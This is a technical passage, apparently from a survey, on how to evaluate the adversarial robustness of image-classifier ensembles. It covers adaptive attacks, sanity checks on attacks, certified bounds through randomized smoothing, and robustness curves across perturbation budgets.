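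The re-test broke one implementation, so codes may still be useful. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture and the way they promoted diversity, and reported that code ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles. They improved the result further with adversarial training designed for codes.

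### ADP under better settings

Tramèr and colleagues expected ADP to need no special attack, because nothing in its training loss seemed likely to mask gradients. But they noticed some odd results in the original paper. At ε = 0.02, ADP's accuracy under attack was 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of an adversarially trained model. PGD also tended to do slightly worse than the same attack started from the original image, although a random start usually helps. The paper had tested many attacks, but several were nearly the same as PGD, so they were likely to fail together.

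They suspected that ten steps of ε/10 were simply too few and too short. They took the trained weights that ADP's designers had released and changed the attack in stages, at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48.4% |
| steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| three runs on each image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
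| Brendel-Bethge attack, repeated | 0% |

Lengthening the step caused the largest single drop, 22 points, and needed no extra computation. The DVERGE paper had also reported a much lower accuracy for ADP than ADP's own paper did, but it tested networks trained for that study, so training could have explained part of the difference. Here the weights were the same, so the attack accounts for the whole fall from 48.4% to zero.

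Running PGD beyond 250 iterations didn't lower the accuracy any further. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the attack had converged, even though the 10% was entirely search gap. The Brendel-Bethge attack found the remaining errors by starting from an image that the model already misclassified, made with a much larger budget of 0.15. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image until the change fits within ε, so it doesn't have to escape the region around the original, where PGD had got stuck.

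Under the working labels, every attack in the table is general. The testers fitted only the settings and the choice of a second algorithm, so a new loss is not always necessary. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete defence and adding complexity only if that attack fails.

A simple attack was enough to defeat EMPIR, the third ensemble, which takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two whose weights and activations use only a few bits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the average. They knew this loss was a poor match for a vote, because an attack needs to mislead only two members and the third's confidence shouldn't matter. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original paper had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1. True robust accuracy can't rise with the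 budget, so it is at most 1.5% at ε = 0.1 too, provided both figures refer to the same model and test images.

### When averaging over random choices fails

A defence that makes random choices needs a different kind of adaptation, because a gradient computed under one choice may be wrong under the next. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws before every step:

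∇ₓ E[L] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss under the i-th draw. The averaging has to happen inside the attack. One of the thirteen defences blends each input with 15 randomly chosen images and averages the network's logits over the blends. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial images, which left roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending process at every step, and 43.9% remained. The same network without the defence kept 42.5%, so blending had added almost nothing.

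Randomized ensembles are a harder case because averaging inside the attack can fail too. When an ensemble has only two or three members, the attacker can calculate the expected loss exactly instead of sampling it. Earlier researchers attacked such ensembles with PGD on that exact average and regarded the attack as adapted to the defence, but Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that a change to the input that raises the average loss may not mislead any member.

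The two-pixel ensemble from before shows how ARC avoids this. Its members have loss gradients of (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1) and margins of 0.02, and the budget is 0.03. A linear member's L∞ distance from its decision boundary is its margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights, here 0.02/1.9 ≈ 0.011. This is within the budget, so ARC begins with the change (+0.03, −0.03), which makes the first member misclassify the input and lowers expected accuracy to 50%. ARC then calculates how large a step would make the second member misclassify it despite the change already made, and arrives at (−0.03, +0.03). The second member is now wrong but the first is correct again, so expected accuracy is still 50%. No attack within the budget could do better, because the two margins always add up to at least 0.034 and so cannot both be negative.

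ARC's advantage is not limited to CIFAR-10. Dbouk and Shanbhag built the same kind of randomized pair for three other datasets, one of them SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset | Budget | Single network, PGD | Pair, PGD on average loss | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

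On each dataset the pair appears to gain at least 11 points over an adversarially trained single network, but the gain disappears under ARC. The same happens under the L2 norm. With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 128/255, ARC lowers the pair's accuracy from 69.21% to 55.44%, below the single network's 62.43%.

### Two defences that misled AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several losses with a gradient-free component, but it does not make a fitted attack unnecessary. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built a model that defeats every part of AutoAttack. They wanted to document how the test fails and did not claim that the model was robust.

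Boytsov and colleagues placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and gave the front network at most one pass of adversarial training at a very low learning rate. The front network hardly alters the image, but it makes the gradients nearly useless. They looked for numerical errors that might explain this and found none.

Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced a single model with a front network to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Boytsov and colleagues then kept three such models and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack keeps a change if the score improves, but with random selection the score may improve only because a different network handled the query. Random selection disrupted Square Attack even without front networks. Three ordinary classifiers selected at random kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, although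 plain PGD left only 2%. Because the front network stops the gradient attacks and random selection stops Square Attack, a model with both stops AutoAttack.

The fitted attack is simple. Because the front network barely changes the image, the attacker can ignore it, run APGD on the frozen classifiers, and submit the result to the complete model. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, for models whose classifiers had themselves had adversarial training at the budget shown:

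| Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | With Square Attack added | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one model, trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| three at random, trained at 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| three at random, trained at 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The search gap in the middle row is at least 72 points, more than sampling error of a few points at most can explain. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model that Boytsov and colleagues found on RobustBench scored 71.1% under AutoAttack. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one. AutoAttack then prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, that points to a version for randomized models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so they had to add Square Attack themselves.

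AutoAttack can work well on a randomized ensemble whose gradients are informative. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front networks. When the networks were trained at 2/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 64% under PGD and 29% under AutoAttack. The members averaged 30% when PGD attacked each one separately. A single altered image can't do more harm to the ensemble than a separate image tailored to each member, so the average of the members' true robust accuracies is a lower bound on the ensemble's accuracy. If PGD measured the members about right, AutoAttack brought the ensemble close to that bound.

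The other case is a defence that its designers believed in, the multi-resolution ensemble of layers from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). They claimed about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-tested it, and the first version of their paper, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported that a fitted attack reduced these accuracies to 4% and 1%.

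Those last two figures came from the bug mentioned earlier. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack repeated PGD. Each round kept the image within 8/255 of the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change reached about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 23.6 after three, and could reach 160 after the full twenty. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake, and the re-test's corrected figures are 11% and 14%.

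Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the defence, built from all 54 layers of a large network, and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This result is compatible with the corrected 14%, because the models and attacks differed and Fort's figure is only an upper bound. The two sides disagree about how much robustness remains, but both of their fitted attacks succeeded on many images where AutoAttack had failed.

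Fort has a separate objection to counting every successful attack as an error. He showed a lecture audience two altered images that the model had misclassified, a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change within the budget turns a picture of a house into a picture of a road, the original label is no longer correct and the model has made no mistake, but robust accuracy still counts it as one. Two images, shown with a short list of possible answers, are not enough to tell how often this happens. It would take a blind test on a random sample of successful attacks to know whether the effect changes robust accuracy by several points or hardly at all.

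The episode also shows a practical weakness of fitted attacks. Their code is often new and only its authors have run it, whereas thousands of people have used AutoAttack's. Someone has to measure an adversarial image's distance from the original before the image counts as proof of an error.

### Can defences that met different attacks be compared?

If every defence faces its own attack, a difference between two scores may reflect the attackers' skill more than the defences' quality. Mahmood and colleagues write that comparisons across papers are invalid when the papers assume different adversaries. They therefore tested nine defences, including ADP and the error-correcting-code ensemble, against the same black-box attacks, with the same data and, where possible, the same architecture. Seven of the nine were only marginally better than an undefended network.

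They are right that two defences should face the same budget, norm, dataset and level of access, since otherwise their scores aren't comparable. But the search algorithm can differ, because robust accuracy is defined by the worst change within the budget, whichever algorithm finds it. As the re-test of GAL and DVERGE showed, the same general attack can overstate one defence's robustness far more than another's. The worst case is also the right standard in practice, because a defender has to publish or deploy a defence before the attacker designs the attack. The attacker can then tailor the attack to that defence and need not use AutoAttack.

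Each defence should therefore be tested against the strongest known attack on it, but defences that nobody has tried hard to break will still tend to rank too high. Suppose one defence keeps 30% after months of attacks by several teams, and another keeps 40% after an afternoon's work by its own designers. Both figures are only upper bounds on the true values, so the second defence may well be the weaker one.

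Reporting results from a common attack suite beside the fitted result deals with part of this problem, because every defence then faces at least the same minimum test. Boytsov and colleagues show that automatic evaluation can fail badly, but still consider it a useful baseline. The comparison can also reveal mistakes, since a fitted attack that does worse than the suite is probably faulty. If it does far better, its distances are worth rechecking, as the multi-resolution case showed.

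Testers can narrow the remaining difference by running each fitted attack on every other defence it applies to. For example, MORA works on any ensemble with a known combining rule, and testers can always try adversarial images made against a single member. Adding these attacks to the suite can only bring the measured values closer to the true values. Tramèr and colleagues insist that fitted attacks cannot be automated, so someone still has to study each new defence and find where its gradients are unreliable.

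## Telling robustness from a failed search

When an attack finds no error on an image, either no change within the budget would cause one or the attack missed a change that would. Measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a list of checks on the attack. Most of the checks compare two results when the tester already knows which should be higher, so the opposite order reveals a fault. Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy all of them.

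### What each check can reveal

Accuracy must reach zero when the budget is large enough. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, and true robust accuracy is zero for every classifier that ever predicts more than one class. A budget of 0.5 is enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The error-correcting-code ensemble's measured accuracy stayed above that level, which revealed that the attack had failed. If measured accuracy levels off well above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect too. If accuracy does reach zero, this shows only that the attack finds errors when they are plentiful.

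Adding iterations to an attack must eventually stop improving it. To check this, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations. If the longer attack fools the model on more images, the shorter one stopped too soon and overestimated the model's robustness. They expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, with a step size of one brightness level, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also reject the objection that longer attacks are unrealistic, because almost any attacker who can run 100 iterations can also run 1,000.

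An iterated attack such as PGD should beat a one-step attack such as FGSM. The image FGSM produces lies within the perturbation budget, so PGD could have found it or a more damaging one. If FGSM does better, PGD probably has a bad step size or a programming error. This check is easy to pass, because even a poor iterated attack usually beats FGSM.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading. The two attacks have to be compared image by image, because their averages can match even when PGD misses images that Square Attack breaks. If each breaks 40 of 100 images, but 15 of Square Attack's successes are on images that PGD missed, PGD has failed on at least 15 images. Passing this check means less for a defence that makes random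 choices, because randomness also disrupts gradient-free attacks, as Boytsov and colleagues' models showed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images, a test that needs neither gradients nor scores.

Adversarial examples made by attacking one member of an ensemble should also be tried on the whole ensemble. Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks from a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, using examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. An ensemble's own members can serve as the substitutes. Attacking each of M members for T iterations takes M × T member passes, the same as one T-iteration attack on the whole ensemble, so adding this check to a single run only about doubles the compute. If a transferred example fools the ensemble on an image where the attack on the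 combined output failed, the main attack missed an error. Resisting the transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness for a defence like DVERGE, because it trains its members to resist exactly this kind of example, and ARC still found images that misled several of them at once.

A tester can also run the same attack on an undefended ensemble. The ADP paper includes this test, and the 23.4% accuracy that remained should have been a warning that the attack was too weak.

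Failing any of these checks is strong evidence that the attack needs repair. It doesn't show that the defence is weak, because a repaired attack might still find few errors. Passing all of them rules out only the faults they test for.

### An ensemble that passes at a high budget

Eight-member GAL with averaged probabilities shows how a bad measurement can pass the high-budget check. Yu and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

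| Budget | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA, multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| ε = 0.02 | 10.75% | 8.71% | 2.97% |
| ε = 0.03 | 0.92% | 1.19% | 0.17% |

At ε = 0.01, the ensemble's accuracy is about twice as high under PGD as under MORA. PGD still appears to work, because accuracy under it falls steadily as ε grows and is almost zero at 0.03. Of the 92.45% of images that the ensemble classifies correctly when unaltered, PGD breaks 60% as many as MORA at ε = 0.01, 91% as many at 0.02 and 99% as many at 0.03. Harmful changes are presumably so common at the largest budget that even a poor search finds one, but rarer at the smallest, where the quality of the search matters much more.

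AutoAttack does slightly worse than PGD at the high budget (0.03) but 16 points better at the medium budget (0.01). A tester who chose between them by their high-budget results would pick PGD, the weaker attack at the medium budget.

The black-box check would also have missed part of the problem. Square Attack is one of AutoAttack's four parts, so on its own it must have left at least 37.46% accuracy at ε = 0.01. A tester who used it to correct the PGD result would still have overestimated accuracy by at least 10 points.

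A tester might respond by reporting only high budgets, where the attacks nearly agree. But there is then almost nothing left to compare. These are the accuracies that multi-target MORA left on eight-member ensembles with averaged probabilities:

| Defence | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TRS | 15.64% | 0.97% | 0.02% |
| GAL | 27.44% | 2.97% | 0.17% |
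| DVERGE | 55.57% | 16.94% | 2.34% |

The four defences' accuracies span 54 points at ε = 0.01 but only about 2 points at 0.03. (The low figures for the TRS ensembles may not be typical of TRS, because Yu and colleagues trained these ensembles themselves and they classified only 73% of unaltered images correctly.) A sound evaluation needs a medium budget to separate the defences and a high budget to test the attack. The tester knows that accuracy should approach zero at a high budget, but nobody knows in advance what it should be at a medium one, so a tester would have no reason to question a figure such as 53.39%.

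### When a plateau means a stuck search

If extra steps no longer lower the accuracy, the attack may have found every error it can reach from its starting points with its current loss, but other errors may remain. PGD stops moving when every pixel either has a zero gradient or has a gradient that pushes it against the edge of its permitted range, where the projection undoes each new step.

This happens in the curved two-pixel ensemble from earlier, where PGD starts at the original image and moves to (+0.03, +0.03). The gradient there still points upwards for both pixels, so PGD stays put however many more steps it runs and never finds the harmful change (+0.03, −0.03).

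Restarts, a new loss or a new starting point can each reveal that a search is stuck:

- A random start finds the error in this example about a third of the time, so ten starts find it about 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten. If accuracy keeps falling as restarts are added, the earlier plateau belonged to individual runs and not to the model.
- A loss that depends only on the first member leads straight to (+0.03, −0.03) from the original image. If a new loss helps with the same start and the same number of steps, the old loss was pointing the wrong way.
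- An attack can start from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, as the Brendel-Bethge attack did to break ADP after PGD had stalled.

The GAL ensemble shows how much a search can gain without any extra iterations. In the following tests at ε = 0.01, Yu and colleagues allowed at most 500 iterations per image and added one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy on eight-member GAL |
|---|---|
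| PGD, fixed step, five restarts | 54.60% |
| momentum added | 53.39% |
| stopping at the first success | 50.53% |
| shrinking step | 37.17% |
| members' own logits added to the loss | 30.51% |
| normalized logits | 29.71% |
| reweighted members | 28.50% |

The usual PGD figure for this ensemble, 53.39%, comes from the version with momentum and a fixed step. The shrinking step accounts for about half of the 26 points between PGD and multi-target MORA, and the changes to the loss account for about a third. The split might differ if the changes were added in another order, but much of the error came from an ordinary fault in the search rather than from the way the ensemble combines its members. MORA overtook PGD and AutoAttack's two gradient losses on this ensemble after 31 iterations, although those attacks had 500.

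In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied when a search should stop. They ran two parts of AutoAttack, APGD and FAB, for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. The iteration that gave the best result varied widely from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default limit. Even the longer limits were sometimes too short. But a late improvement doesn't always change robust accuracy, because APGD can keep raising the loss on an image the model already misclassifies.

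They propose replacing the fixed limit with a solver that stops when its solution is close to stationary, meaning that no small permitted change would noticeably improve it. This shows whether the search has settled, but not whether it settled on a harmless best point or a poor local one, because (+0.03, +0.03) in the two-pixel example is stationary too. Restarts and new losses are still necessary, and if none of them lowers the accuracy, real robustness is better supported but not proven.

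### Lower bounds from proofs

A proof can establish that no harmful change exists within the budget, while a failed search cannot. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, and is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that designers of diverse ensembles had tested them only with existing attacks and had not tried to certify them.

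For an ensemble that sums logits, a proof can start from bounds on the members. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) takes this approach. Suppose that member t's margin over some wrong class is at least bₜ + Lₜ·δ for every change δ within the budget, where bₜ is a number and Lₜ a list of weights, one per pixel. With non-negative weights αₜ on the members, the ensemble's margin under an L∞ budget is then at least

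Σₜ αₜbₜ − ε · ‖ Σₜ αₜLₜ ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. If this is positive for every wrong class, the image is certified.

Opposing gradients mislead attacks, but they can also make robustness easier to prove. In the linear version of the two-pixel ensemble, both members have b = 0.02, and L is (−1, 0.9) for one and (0.9, −1) for the other. Each member alone has a bound of 0.02 − 0.03 × 1.9 = −0.037, so neither is certified. Their weights largely cancel in the sum, so the ensemble's bound is 0.04 − 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.034, and the ensemble is provably robust on this image. PGD reaches exactly 0.034, matching the bound.

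A looser proof that adds the two separate bounds would give −0.074, which does not certify robustness. So a failed proof of robustness, like a failed search for a harmful change, is not evidence of the opposite. In deep networks, approximations at each layer can make the bounds very loose.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier G from a base classifier F, which may be an ensemble. G adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with F, and predicts the most common class. Suppose F assigns a noisy copy to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B:

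P( F(x + noise) = A ) ≥ p_A ≥ p_B ≥ P( F(x + noise) = c ) for every other class c

Then G still predicts A after any change whose L2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. The theorem works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies assigned to each class cannot change much.

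The theorem holds regardless of how F classifies an input. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proves that the same radius holds for a weighted average of members' probabilities, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies majority voting.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why an ensemble makes a good base. Noise makes each member's margin fluctuate, and averaging the logits of k members reduces the variance to

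(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

of its value for one member, where ζ is the correlation between members. With ten members and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 55%. If the average margin favours the right class, fewer noisy copies end up in a wrong one, so p_A and the radius increase. The members needed no special diversity training. Horváth and colleagues used the same architecture and training method for all of them and changed only the random seed.

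They estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If the lower bound on p_A was not above one half, the classifier abstained, and the image did not count as certified. These are their certified accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 test images with σ = 0.5 and ResNet-110 members:

| Training | Members | Radius 0 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
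| noisy images | 1 | 65.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| noisy images | 10 | 69.0% | 40.0% | 9.6% |
| consistent outputs under noise | 1 | 63.2% | 42.0% | 16.4% |
| consistent outputs under noise | 10 | 65.0% | 44.8% | 19.8% |
| adversarial training of the smoothed model | 1 | 52.6% | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| adversarial training of the smoothed model | 10 | 52.4% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

At radius 0.75, using ten members adds 7.6 points with the simplest training but only 1.4 points, or seven images, with adversarial training. This fits the explanation, since averaging helps less when the members are already steady under noise. Certifying one image with ten members takes a million forward passes, because each member classifies 100,000 noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues cut the number of copies by a factor of up to 55 by stopping early on images that were easy to decide.

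### The bracket between certificate and attack

For one model, one set of images and one budget in a given norm, the two kinds of measurement enclose the true value:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a proof covers 40% of the images and the best attack fails on 60%, the 20% that withstood the attack but have no proof are undecided. For smoothed models, the certified results also have a small chance of being wrong because they rely on sampling.

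The gap is often wide. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as persistent and attributes part of it to the statistics. Testers often replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which certifies nothing unless p_A is above one half. If the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and σ is 0.5, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.23. But the full formula requires confidence limits for several classes at once, which makes each limit more conservative and shrinks the radius. Delattre and colleagues group the unlikely classes to reduce this loss. Better statistics did not explain the whole gap, and they obtained a larger radius by also accounting for how quickly the base classifier's output can change.

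Both ends of the bracket have to describe the same model. Smoothing builds a new classifier and certifies that one, as explained in *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). A smoothed GAL ensemble would make different predictions from the original, so its certificate could not be a lower bound for the 27.44% accuracy the original kept under MORA. An attacker testing the bracket must likewise attack the smoothed model, not its base.

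Some recent certified ensembles also add defences aimed at attacks. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train each member with a different level of noise, then either weight the members by their certified accuracy or combine them with a median, which a few extreme outputs cannot dominate. They report higher average certified accuracy than earlier methods and greater resistance to gradient attacks. The second result is much weaker evidence of robustness, because they add noise at prediction time specifically to obscure the gradients. Obscured gradients can make attacks fail and so raise the upper end of the bracket, but they cannot raise the lower end, which depends only on how the model classifies noisy copies of the input.

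L2 certificates can also give lower bounds on accuracy at the L∞ budgets used to attack ensembles. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives an L2 distance of 55.4ε, so a radius of 0.75 covers ε = 0.01 and a radius of 1.75 covers 8/255. The adversarially trained, smoothed ensemble of Horváth and colleagues therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 25.0% at 8/255, apart from sampling error. Eight-member DVERGE has an accuracy of at most 2.34% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.03. The smoothed ensemble is therefore more robust at 8/255, and no stronger attack can reverse the order. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is about 52%, compared with 92% for DVERGE.

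## Robust accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget

Certificates and attacks bound robust accuracy at one budget, but that accuracy can change greatly with the budget. Eight-member DVERGE, for example, lost almost all its remaining accuracy between ε = 0.01 and 0.03. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy over a range of budgets, so a reader can see where a defence stops working.

### From distances to a curve

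For each test image, let r be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, measured in the chosen norm. If the classifier is wrong without any change, r = 0. An attacker with budget ε can cause an error on every image whose r is at most ε, so the true robust accuracy is the share of images with a larger distance:

R(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 if rᵢ > ε, otherwise 0 ]

In the two-pixel linear classifier from the first section, the margin starts at 0.4 and falls by 16 per unit of budget, so r = 0.4/16 = 0.025. PGD succeeded there because its budget of 0.03 was larger than r.

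Suppose that five test images have these invented distances for two ensembles:

- ensemble A: 0, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.035
- ensemble B: 0.009, 0.012, 0.014, 0.016 and 0.018

A's curve starts at 80%, because A gets one image wrong with no attack. It drops by 20 points at each of the other four distances and reaches zero at 0.035. B's curve starts at 100% and reaches zero at 0.018.

| Budget | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
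|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With thousands of images, the steps are so small that the curve looks smooth.

### Two ways to measure the curve

A tester can run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several budgets and join the points. Each point requires a separate attack, and the tester learns nothing about the budgets in between. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image, which is more efficient. If the attack succeeds at one budget, the tester tries a smaller one, and if it fails, a larger one. Ten attacks narrow a range of 0 to 0.1 to an interval about 0.0001 wide. But the search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. Real attacks can violate this assumption, as FGSM did when it overshot an adversarial region. A single failure of this kind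 sends the search towards budgets that are too large.

The other way is to run a minimum-norm attack, which searches directly for the smallest change that makes the ensemble misclassify an image. One run gives the size of that change, or distance, for each image. The tester sorts the distances, and the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of distances above it, as in the example.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned AutoAttack's APGD into an attack of this kind. The attack first estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the classifier as linear, then takes gradient steps within that radius. It shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far when it succeeds, and expands the radius when it fails. At checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

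No attack can find a distance below the true one, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

The two methods can also check each other. Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest harmful change to each of 60 CIFAR-10 images, then ran a fixed-budget attack at 0.8 and 1.2 times that distance. If both searches were perfect, every image would survive at 0.8 and none at 1.2. Under L1.5, one of two uncommon norms they tried, 98.33% survived at 0.8 and 13% at 1.2. The fixed-budget attack therefore found a smaller harmful change than the first search had for one image, but missed a known harmful change for about eight.

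### When curves cross

Ensemble B is more accurate than A at ε = 0.01 but less accurate at 0.02, so which ensemble ranks higher depends on the budget tested. The DVERGE paper's tests show a similar reversal in trained ensembles, where adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy at 0.01 but lowered it at 0.03 and above.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared two adversarially trained single networks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. The one trained with TRADES had higher robust accuracy than the one trained with PGD at ε = 0.05, but lower at ε = 0.15. The larger budget is about 38 brightness levels, so this reversal matters little to someone concerned with changes of 8 levels.

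Two networks' robust accuracy curves can cross under very different measures of distance. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) limited how much brightness an attacker could move between pixels, and how far. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel. At that radius, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.7% accuracy to 3%, while a network with provable L∞ robustness fell only from 66% to 61%. But at a radius of 0.01, the attack fooled the ordinary network on only a quarter of the images, so it was still more accurate than the provably robust network was without any attack.

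Liang and colleagues suggest that the familiar trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy may arise because different models perform best at different perturbation budgets. Accuracy on unaltered images is the value of the robust accuracy curve at ε = 0.

An attack that overstates one model's accuracy by 10 points at small budgets but not at large ones can make the measured curves cross when the true curves do not, or hide a true crossing. This is a risk with ensembles, because PGD overstated the accuracy of eight-member GAL far more at ε = 0.01 than at 0.03.

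### Which budgets mean something

All curves reach zero when the budget is large enough, so comparing them there doesn't distinguish the defenses. Long before that point, the perturbations may also change what the image shows. Carlini and colleagues explain that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small perturbations don't change the true class. They note that people can often still read MNIST digits under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. They also report that the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different class is less than 9, so an attacker with that budget could turn at least half of the digits into real images of another class.

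These limits leave a wide choice of budgets. Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the usual L∞ budget of about 0.03 and found none. Benchmark designers justify it on the grounds that the true label should stay the same, but many other budgets also meet that condition. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues used a fixed budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 that Croce and Hein used a year later.

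The same budget can also be large for one image and small for another. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, Liang and colleagues used FAB to estimate the L∞ distances for one adversarially trained network. The standard deviation (0.0220) was almost as large as the median (0.0245). They prefer to report the distances, partly because these show which images are easiest to attack.

For a security claim, the range has to include the budget stated for the defence, measured in the stated norm. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside these limits may reveal a useful fact about a model but does not break the defence, which was never claimed to resist it. As a check on the attack, the range should also start at zero and extend until measured accuracy reaches zero. Wong and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network against their own attack, and its accuracy was still above zero at the largest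 radius they tested. Readers can't tell from such a curve whether the network resists larger perturbations or the attack has failed.

The budgets tested within the range need not be evenly spaced. DVERGE tests budgets from 0.01 to 0.07, but the accuracy of its three-member ensemble falls from 91.3% with no perturbation to 37.4% at 0.01 and 2.2% at 0.03. Most of the fall is therefore below the smallest budget tested, and accuracy barely changes across most of the others. For ensembles trained only for diversity, budgets of 1/255 to 5/255 (about 0.004 to 0.02) would show much more of the fall.

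### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues tried to rank defences without choosing a budget. They tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of values changed) as well as L∞ and L2.

They began with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, some of which don't work under every norm. Each attack ran for 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes. They added versions aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, where the attack allowed it, five random restarts. Taking the smallest distance that any run found for each image gives the lowest curve the pool can produce, which they call the attack frontier.

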